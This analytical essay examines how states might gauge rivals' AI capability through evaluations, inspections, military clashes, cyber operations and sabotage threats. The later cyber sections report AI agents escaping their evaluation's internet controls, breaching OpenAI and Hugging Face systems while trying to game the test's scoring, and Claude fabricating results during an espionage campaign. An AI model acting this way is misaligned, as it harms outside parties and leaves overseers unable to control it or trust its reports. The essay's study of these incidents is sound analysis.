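A test can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. Only six of the tasks in AISI's main cyber test would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A far more capable model would have done the same, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

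### How soon does a measurement go stale?

AISI also estimates how fast cyber capability is growing, using the length of tasks that leading models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends, but AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included.

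These estimates depend on a small number of models and very few long tasks. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determines it. But for most tasks, AISI relies on experts' guesses about how long a person would take.

The table shows how much the task length would grow after a measurement at each of these rates.

| Age of the measurement | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4.2 months |
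|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 7.2 times |

Growth in task length is not the same as growth in military strength. AISI says its evidence does not show how these capabilities would work against defended systems. Settlement terms also depend on relative strength. If both sides' models improve at the same rate, an old estimate of the ratio between them stays accurate. If one side's task length doubles every 4.7 months and the other's every 8 months, the ratio of the first side's task length to the second's doubles in a little under a year.

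In the two-type example, suppose a weak rival has a 10 percent chance each month of becoming strong, whether or not anyone tests it. If the rival is equally likely to start weak or strong, a perfect test is worth 0.10 of the prize. It keeps that value for almost four months, because the rival's progress makes a low offer riskier by the same amount with or without the test. After that the test loses value, and after about ten and a half months it is worth nothing, because even a rival that had tested weak would probably be strong by then and the uninformed side would make the safe offer whatever the result.

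### Disagreement about the balance of power

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. This extends Blainey's account of war to AI. As in Smith and Stam's model, governments can disagree even if neither side keeps secrets.

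Secrecy and deception could make the disagreement worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an AI breakthrough could surprise rivals, and that AI could generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. Evidence of strength that is easy to fake would be no more credible than a rival's own claims.

Formal bargaining theory has also begun to appear in work on AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games by Fearon and Powell, but in its model a state's intentions are hidden, not its strength. One state may gain a decisive advantage from AI, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival may attack first out of fear. The paper compares four ways for the first state to signal restraint at some loss to itself, including accepting a loss immediately and tying its own hands.

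A test of strength could be harmful in that situation. If it proved that a state was about to gain a decisive advantage, its rival still wouldn't know how the state would use that advantage. The rival might become more eager to attack, as in the earlier example of a skirmish that reveals a coming shift in power.

### Demonstrations and outside evaluators

A state can show its rival how strong its AI is by demonstrating it. Solving a problem the rival chose would be more convincing than publishing a test score, because the model's developer can choose the test and the harness. But a demonstration can't show that the state has nothing better in reserve, which is what a rival worried about a surprise most wants to know.

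Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims, sometimes with extensive access. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and information about incidents inside the company. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

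A foreign government has even more reason to be cautious, because it can't tell which results would never have reached it. Evaluators working permanently inside a company could see unreleased models and follow their progress, so their measurements would be less out of date. But a rival would still have to trust the evaluators, and the company's own government might fear that they would reveal too much.

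Allies can share evaluations more easily than rivals, for whom sharing could be dangerous, since neither ally expects the other to use the findings in a war against it. In May 2026, for instance, AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on evaluation methods and to share research findings.

### Why inspections can expose a state to attack

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals often reject inspections even though an agreement would save both sides the expense of an arms race. In its model, one state monitors another that could arm in secret. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

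Monitoring deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, k is the cost of an attempt and δ is the discount factor. S is the total amount that the agreement saves the two sides. G is how much more the arming state would get if it succeeded than if the agreement collapsed.

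Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 20 over all periods, the discount factor is 0.95 and an attempt costs 0.1. Without an agreement, the monitoring state would attack immediately, which would be worth 10 to it and 8 to the arming state, so S is 2. A newly armed state could get 14, so G is 6. If secret arming has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must have at least a 43 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 78 percent, even if the inspectors learn nothing else.

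Faster arming also makes it riskier for inspectors to learn anything else. Under Coe and Vaynman's second condition, inspections can raise the monitoring state's value for war from 10 to about 10.9 in the slower case before the agreement fails, but only to about 10.3 in the faster case. If AI lets a state gain a military advantage quickly, an agreement needs closer inspections and can survive fewer accidental disclosures.

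Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal weaknesses in its forces, while France would not accept comprehensive limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which states could monitor through espionage. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Like Fearon, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his regime.

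Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and look different from civilian vessels. AI resembles cyber weapons in this respect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) studies how far a technology's civilian uses complicate arms control. The same AI model might write commercial software and help plan an air raid.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to an agreement limiting the most advanced AI. Inspectors who check that an army is not using one kind of weapon may learn which weapons it does use. The paper suggests states could reduce this danger by keeping the data centres that train the most advanced models separate from those that run AI for the military. Inspectors could then check for banned training without entering military sites.

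That would help more with an agreement to limit AI than with an estimate of relative strength. Coe and Vaynman say that arming, unlike the balance of power, is not inherently hard to observe. Inspectors could count the chips in a training centre and still not know how well an army would use the resulting model.

### What the United States and China have agreed to share

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that the White House did not specify which incidents would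 count or what information the two sides would share.

In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would share methods but not necessarily results. This could still reduce disagreement about public models, because the two governments would have less reason to interpret the same score differently, but it would not reveal their secret models. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

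The incident channel might reveal more about strength, though that is not its purpose. If a government reports that an AI agent has escaped its controls and broken into a foreign network, it also reveals that the agent could do this. A government that wants to hide that capability has a reason to report late or leave out technical details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

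## Would a limited military clash expose AI capability?

Test scores, satellite images and official statements reveal little about how well a rival's forces use AI, or whether its systems would keep working against an enemy that adapts. A short clash would test both. But an observer mostly sees who won, and that depends on pilots, missiles, intelligence, training and luck as well as AI.

### How much difference the AI makes

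Suppose a side wins 50 percent of its engagements with ordinary AI and 55 percent with good AI, and an observer thinks the side is equally likely to have either. A victory is then only 1.1 times as probable with good AI as with ordinary AI. In the other case in the table, the AI determines who wins the engagement.

| Effect of the AI | Chance of winning with good AI | Chance of winning with ordinary AI | Belief in good AI after one victory | Engagements needed for 95 percent confidence |
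|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Nearly 600 |
| Decides the engagement | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 |

In the earlier two-type example, the uninformed side makes a better offer only once it is two-thirds sure that its opponent is strong. If good AI makes the opponent strong but the advantage is small, the uninformed side would have to see the opponent win eight engagements in a row before improving its offer. A single clash would not change the offer, so it would not be worth any loss or risk of escalation. Yet an advantage too small to notice in a clash can still matter a great deal in a long war, as in the model with ten forts.

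Even a large effect of AI on the fighting is hard to recognise if something else could have produced the same result. Suppose a side wins 90 percent of the time if it has good AI, a missile with a longer range than its enemy expects, or both, and 10 percent of the time if it has neither. An observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the side has good AI and, independently, a 50 percent chance that it has the longer-range missile. If the side wins, the observer's estimate that it has good AI rises to 64 percent. If the observer later learns that the missile had a longer range, the estimate falls back to 50 percent, because the side would have won just as often with the missile alone. If it learns that the missile was ordinary, the estimate rises to 90 percent. Later findings about why a side won can therefore be more informative than the victory.

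### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there early on 7 May. About 110 aircraft then fought for an hour, and Pakistan shot down at least one Rafale, a modern French-made fighter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), a report to the US Congress, describes the clash as the first combat use of three modern Chinese weapons: the J-10 fighter, the PL-15 air-to-air missile and the HQ-9 air defence system.

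Even the number of Indian aircraft lost that night is in dispute.

| Source | Indian aircraft lost on 7 May |
|---|---|
| Pakistan's government | Six |
| India's government | Admits losses but gives no number |
| France's air force chief | Has seen evidence of three, including one Rafale |
| Stimson Center, an American think tank | Finds evidence of up to four |

The causes are even less certain. Shah and Patel (2025), in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, interviewed officials from both countries for Reuters. The Indian officials blamed faulty intelligence. Their pilots thought they were safe beyond about 150 km, but Pakistani officials said the missile came from about 200 km away. The Pakistani officials also credited a network that let the J-10s switch off their radars and use data from a Swedish-made surveillance plane, and said they had disrupted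 Indian sensors and communications. The Indian officials denied that this disruption had blinded the Rafales but conceded that it had affected a Russian-made Sukhoi. An Indian defence attaché said another reason was that political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military sites and air defences.

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), written a few weeks after the clash, adds that surface-to-air missiles or even friendly fire could explain some of the losses. Nobody in Shah and Patel's account credits AI. Software must have helped combine data from different sensors, but outsiders can't tell how much of that software was AI or how much difference it made.

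They also can't be sure whose capability they were watching. *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks how much Chinese satellites helped Pakistan. If the satellites relayed data to missiles in flight, the battle tested the kind of long-range network that China would rely on against American forces. An Indian general accused China of supplying "live inputs" but gave no evidence, and Pakistan denied it. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, points to circumstantial evidence that the Swedish-made plane may have guided the missiles. If it did, the result is weaker evidence about Chinese equipment alone.

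Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Reuters that the air battle between India and Pakistan did not prove either side's equipment superior, and that the side with the best picture of what was happening won. His reading fits the evidence better than more confident ones, since many other causes remain possible. A retired Chinese colonel, quoted in the BBC's *Is China the winner in the India-Pakistan conflict?*, called the battle "a big advertisement for the Chinese weapons industry", and shares in the J-10's manufacturer rose by up to 40 percent.

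Efforts to sell weapons also distorted the evidence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says Chinese embassies used the clash to promote weapons sales. Citing French intelligence, it also accused China of using fake social media accounts to spread AI-generated and video game images of supposed Rafale debris. Its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) later corrected errors about China's part in that campaign.

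The first night was also a poor guide to the next three days. India changed its tactics, and its BrahMos cruise missiles repeatedly got through Pakistan's air defences. On 10 May India said it had struck at least nine air bases and radar sites. The Stimson Center concludes that Pakistan is seriously vulnerable to Indian air attack, which few people would have inferred from the battle on 7 May. Both governments declared victory, so their views of relative strength did not converge, at least in public.

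### Frontier models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war was far larger than a limited test, but it is the best-documented case of an army using the most advanced commercial AI models in combat. The sources vary widely in quality.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, confirmed in March that his forces used "advanced AI tools". According to DefenseScoop, he did not name them and said that humans would always decide what to shoot. In June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting system, had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He added that Maven now used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that the government filed his statement to defend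 an xAI data centre's power supply against an environmental lawsuit, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

Government lawyers went further than Stanley and credited the 2,000 strikes to Grok itself, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is hard to reconcile with press reports from the first days of the war, in which unnamed sources said that Maven was running on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays those sources' claim that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Nobody outside the government can say how much either model contributed.

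A rival could learn from the war that American forces use AI on a large scale and can strike very quickly. They hit about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the United States also had overwhelming superiority in aircraft and weapons, and it had prepared many of the targets in advance. A rival can't tell from the number of strikes how much the AI added, because there is no similar campaign fought without AI to compare it with.

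The outcome reveals even less about AI capability. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after a month, and that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had also fought long, indecisive wars in Korea and Vietnam with superior firepower and no AI of this kind. An indecisive result is therefore about as likely with good AI as with ordinary AI, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

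Two enemies may use the same model. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that, according to Anthropic, an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. If both sides in a clash used the same model, the winner's advantage would have to come from something else, such as better data or better-trained staff.

### Drones in Ukraine

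AI's contribution is easier to see when it does one narrow job many times. In Ukraine, electronic jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones now use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch to the target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

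Each hit is five times as probable if the drone has this AI, because its success rate is then 75 percent instead of 15 percent. Two hits would raise an observer's belief that the drone has it from 0.50 to 0.96. This is close to the case in which AI decides the engagement, but only if the observer knows that jamming had cut the link between the drone and its pilot. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can also hit targets despite jamming, with a human pilot in control throughout. A drone's ability to follow a tank reveals almost nothing about the large models that its owner might use to plan a war.

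### Hidden reserves and fast repairs

A state can fight a small clash without its best systems. According to Defense News (2025), photographs show that India recovered wreckage from PL-15Es, the export version of the PL-15 missile. The Aviationist (2025) reports that the 150 km range Indian pilots relied on was that of a range-limited version. If the shot really came from 200 km, either the export missile flies further than its published range or Pakistan also had a better version. China's own air force may have something better still. The problem is worse for AI, because investigators can identify a missile from its wreckage but may find no trace of a model that ran in a distant data centre.

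The information a clash reveals may also soon be out of date. New Kerala's *US Military "Rearming and Retooling" During West Asia Ceasefire, Says CENTCOM* quotes Cooper as saying during a ceasefire with Iran that his forces were "adjusting our tactics, techniques and procedures". A developer can correct a software fault within days and send the new version to every unit at once.

Replacing a whole model takes longer than fixing a small software fault. Just before the war with Iran began, the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products from government systems after a dispute over their military use, but gave agencies six months to remove them. The government acknowledged in March that its forces were still using Claude in the war. A rival that found a weakness in the model might therefore have had months to exploit it, compared with perhaps only days for a small software fault.

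### Who else learns?

Other countries can study a clash without losing aircraft or soldiers. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in The Express Tribune, expected air forces in China, the United States and Europe to look closely at which tactics and equipment had worked over Kashmir. China had better access than most. Its air force chief visited Pakistan in July 2025 and, according to two Pakistani officials, discussed how Pakistan had used Chinese equipment against the Rafale. China probably learned more than India did about why Pakistan won and India lost the aircraft.

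Outsiders can draw similar lessons from the war in Ukraine. The US commission cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that about 600 Chinese troops would train at Russian bases in 2025 and learn about tactics used against forces with NATO equipment. Russia has also reportedly used a Chinese laser weapon in the war.

A state that starts a clash to measure one rival also reveals its own methods, both to that rival and to all the others. Revealing them to the opponent can by itself cancel the value of the test. If a more powerful rival is also watching, the state could lose more in later bargaining with that rival than was at stake in the original dispute.

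### Lives and the risk of nuclear war

The clash between India and Pakistan lasted four days and killed fewer than 200 people, according to the Stimson Center. More than 50 of them died near the line that divides Kashmir, where the two sides fought mostly with guns and mortars and new technology played little part.

The fighting between India and Pakistan also included something close to a deliberate test. India's government said that several hundred drone attacks on its territory were meant "to test the AD [air defence] systems and gather intelligence". At the time, Pakistan publicly denied carrying out the attacks. When India struck Pakistani air defences in response, many Pakistanis therefore saw the strikes as new aggression. Keeping a test secret can make the enemy's response look unprovoked and push both sides towards a larger war.

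The danger worried American officials enough that they changed policy. On 8 May, Vice President Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after what CNN described as alarming intelligence, he telephoned India's prime minister to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. That night, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. The fighting stopped on 10 May after American officials talked to both sides. The ceasefire doesn't show that the risk was small, and even a small risk of nuclear war would outweigh the value of the rough evidence such a clash provides.

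### Does only combat show whether AI works?

The best argument for learning from a clash is that nothing else shows whether a military system works as a whole. Researchers can test a model in a laboratory, but in a war it has to work with damaged sensors, tired staff, unreliable communications and an enemy trying to deceive it. The air battle of 7 May supports this argument, because Pakistan's ability to link equipment from several countries surprised many outsiders, and India is now trying to build a similar network.

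Combat is most informative when a system fails. Suppose a reliable AI system fails visibly in 5 percent of clashes and an unreliable one in 40 percent. If an observer initially gives the system a 0.5 probability of being reliable, a failure lowers that probability to 0.11, while a clash without one raises it only to 0.61. A short clash can expose a badly flawed system, but it can't show that a system will keep working through a long war. Iran's forces were also much weaker than China's or Russia's, so even a perfect American performance against them would not show how the United States would perform against a stronger opponent.

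Outsiders often can't tell why something failed, either. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. A rival can't tell from the strike whether the AI caused the error, repeated one already in the data or had no part in it.

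The American military could answer the question by examining its records. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that an army that doesn't assess the effects of its AI operations can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse. An army that does assess them may know much more about its own AI after a clash than its enemy does. If both sides saw who won but only one learned what its AI had contributed, the clash could make war more likely, as private tests can in Gibilisco and colleagues' model.

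## Would cyber operations or sabotage expose AI capability?

A government could also test a rival through computer networks. AI can now do much of the work in a cyber operation, so the result depends less on pilots and missiles than it would in a military clash. The attacker finds out how well the target defends its networks, while the target may find out how well the attacker can break in. A government therefore learns more about how good a rival's AI is at hacking from being attacked than from attacking.

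A cyber operation can reveal the attacker's AI capability to the target only if the target notices the attack. Cyber operations rely on the kind of clandestine capability that Green and Long study, so a successful one may stay hidden for months, and the method may stop working once the target discovers it.

### When to use a method that may work only once

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model a state that has a secret way into a rival's computers, such as a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about. Each year the state sees how much is at stake and chooses whether to use the method or save it.

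P is the chance that the method will still work next year if the state saves it, and S is the chance that it will still work if the state uses it. A payoff next year is worth w times the same payoff now. The state uses the method only when the stakes reach some threshold. If h is the chance of that in any year, and G is the average size of the stakes when it happens, the method is worth

V = hG / [1 − wP + hw(P − S)].

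In their main example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, the best threshold is 3, and the method's value, V, is 5.77. Using the method this year reduces its expected future value by w(P − S)V, or about 2.1, so stakes of 1 or 2 don't justify using it.

The first four rows of the table are Axelrod and Iliev's results. The last two come from applying their formula to stakes that double at each step. This is closer to international politics, where a rare crisis can matter far more than an ordinary year.

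| Possible stakes | Chance the method survives a year unused | Chance it survives being used | Lowest stakes that justify using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 32 |

A limited test usually takes place when little else is at stake, so the information alone would have to be worth losing the method. A state is most likely to use a method that would soon stop working anyway, or one that the target probably won't notice. It may keep its best methods hidden until a major crisis.

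A period without attacks is therefore weak evidence that a rival lacks such methods. Suppose a rival that has them would attack only in the most serious one in six years, and would replace any method it lost. If an observer initially put the probability that the rival has them at 0.50, five years without an attack would lower it to 0.29. If half of all attacks go unnoticed, five years without a known attack would lower it only to 0.39.

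Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for software flaws, any one secret flaw is less likely to last, so states have more reason to use it early. AI that finds flaws quickly should have the same effect. When they wrote, others had independently found only about 3 to 5 percent of the known flaws in two popular web browsers within three years, and the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. Those figures predate AI systems that can search for flaws on their own, so attack methods may now become useless sooner than they did then.

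Their example of a capability used too early comes from trade. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. But the episode had exposed a dependence on China, so Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere to prevent China from using the same pressure again.

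### Why cyber threats are hard to prove

A state with a secret way into a rival's networks might reveal it to seek concessions instead of using it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* why this rarely works. A threat detailed enough to convince the target also reveals what to repair. A vague threat avoids this problem, but a state without the capability could make it too. By contrast, the Soviet Union could parade its nuclear missiles through Red Square because knowing about them did not help anyone stop them.

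A secret advantage can also make a bargain impossible. Suppose A and B both think A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, in which each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 of the prize. A then secretly breaks into B's command network, and its real chance of winning rises to 0.8. A will now accept no share smaller than 0.7, but B, unaware of the break-in, will concede no more than 0.6. If A tells B about the break-in, B can repair the network and bring A's chance back to 0.5.

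If the repairs would take too long, B would concede up to 0.9. But Gartzke and Lindsay, who write mainly about nuclear command systems, point out that B might attack while it still can, or go back on the deal once it has made repairs. B might also wrongly believe that A has broken in, which would let A bluff. Even if the repair succeeds, B learns that A has hostile intentions, which can make the crisis worse.

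The wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) suggest that overconfidence is more dangerous than fear. Worry about hidden weaknesses in their own systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players were more likely to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces when they had access to the enemy's systems and were confident the access would work.

Some cyber attacks are meant to be seen. After the discovery of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco and infected 30,000 workstations with malicious software. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. The attack also showed the limits of Iran's capability. Programming mistakes suggested haste, the company's critical systems were on separate networks, and the cleanup took only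 four days.

### Do cyber attacks predict success in war?

A cyber attack would be good evidence of military strength if skill at hacking helped states do better on the battlefield. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) tested part of this in *Invisible Digital Front* by examining whether cyber attacks change how an enemy fights in the short term. They collected records of 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 physical operations in Ukraine, mostly from 2014 to 2016, and interviewed 14 participants and experts. They also studied 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria from 2011 to 2016.

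Kostyuk and Zhukov found that bursts of cyber attacks had little or no effect on violence by the enemy. That violence should have fallen if the attacks had put effective pressure on the enemy, or risen if they had provoked it. Hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble responding to events on the battlefield and didn't respond much to each other's attacks. Kostyuk and Zhukov compare this to the early use of aircraft in the First World War, when armies had not yet learned how to combine them with ground operations.

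Their data consist mostly of simple attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. They include only events reported by more than one source, so the most secret operations are likely to be missing. A cyber operation can also help an army without changing the enemy's behaviour within days, for example by collecting intelligence. Still, Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, reached a similar conclusion about the much larger war that began in 2022. Russia's cyber operations apparently had little military impact, partly because of its own limitations and partly because of the defences Ukraine and its partners had built.

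AI could make this evidence out of date. Kostyuk and Zhukov attribute the weak effects partly to the time it takes to study a target, find its weaknesses and write the code, which makes it hard to coordinate an attack with events on the ground. AI can shorten each of these steps. But nobody has yet repeated their analysis for a war in which both sides used AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Until somebody does, a successful AI cyber attack is good evidence of hacking skill but weak evidence of strength in war.

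### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

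The campaign revealed a lot about what AI agents could do, but very little about Chinese AI, because the model was American. It showed that the group could organise such an operation with somebody else's model and mostly standard tools, but not whether China had a better model of its own. A group with good Chinese models might have had less reason to use Claude, but it might also have chosen an American model to disguise the attack's origin.

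Anthropic could measure the AI's share of the work because the operation ran on its systems. The targets could have noticed the speed, which peaked at several operations per second, but ordinary automated software is fast too. If the group had run a model on its own computers, the targets might have known about the break-in without learning that AI had done most of the work.

Even the attackers could not tell how well an intrusion had gone without checking Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have found passwords that worked when they did not, and secrets that were already public. If a government used AI to test a rival's defences, a false report of success would make the rival look weaker than it was.

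### The Hugging Face incident of 2026

The second case arose from a company's evaluation rather than a test by a state. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cyber skills of several models when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

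The agents were trying to do well in the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym, while METR later judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. Neither account suggests that anyone told them to measure Hugging Face's defences or do as much damage as possible, so the incident gives only a lower bound on what they could have done.

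OpenAI said that the main model involved in the incident was for internal use only and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Foreign governments therefore learned that the company had an unreleased model that could take part in a large, coordinated attack on a real company, which tests of public models could not have shown. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, and Hugging Face is not a military network. The incident also showed that OpenAI could not reliably control its own systems. A rival might conclude that American AI was powerful, that it would be hard to use safely in a war, or both.

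The table shows how long it took for information about each case to come out.

| Stage | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, in mid-September 2025 | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible |
| When the public learned of the attack | 13 November 2025 | 16 July 2026, three days after it ended |
| When the public learned whose model it was | 13 November 2025 | 21 July 2026 |
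| When the developer published its full report | November 2025 | 26 August 2026 |

Anthropic waited about two months before announcing the campaign publicly, although it told the authorities and some affected organisations earlier. Hugging Face reported its breach quickly but couldn't say whose models were behind it, and OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

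CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. By the time the full report appeared, the evidence from May was over three months old. At the pace of progress AISI estimates, it was probably a poor guide to what the newest models could do.

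Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for much of what they learned. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, which covered only events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had reasons to publish as much as it did because it was a private company under pressure from customers and regulators, but a government that had just learned how well its secret AI could attack would have little reason to do the same.

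### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Sabotage aims to slow or disable a project, not just read its files. It is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state close to building AI far more capable than people could threaten its rivals' survival, so they would have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded. It also argues that if every state expects such sabotage, none can gain by racing for dominance.

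They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The possible attacks escalate from spying and covert interference with training, to open cyber attacks on power supplies, to missile strikes on data centres. They want states to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and consider mutual inspections.

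How well the threat works depends on the chance that rivals would notice an attempt at dominance in time and stop it. Call that chance r. If success would be worth G to the state making the attempt, and being sabotaged would cost it L, the threat deters it only if

r > G / (G + L).

If G equals L, r, the chance that the rival notices and stops the attempt, has to be above one half to deter it. If the state values dominance at ten times what it stands to lose, r has to be above 91 percent. A rival with a 95 percent chance of noticing the attempt and a 95 percent chance of stopping it once noticed would fall just short, at about 90 percent. The deterrent is therefore weakest against a state that places an enormous value on dominance, unless the rival can threaten a larger loss or keep trying to stop the attempt until it succeeds.

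Critics doubt that rivals would notice a breakthrough in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a state watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers with a model that competed with leading American ones while using much less computing power. A state could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Intensive spying may also look like preparation for an attack.

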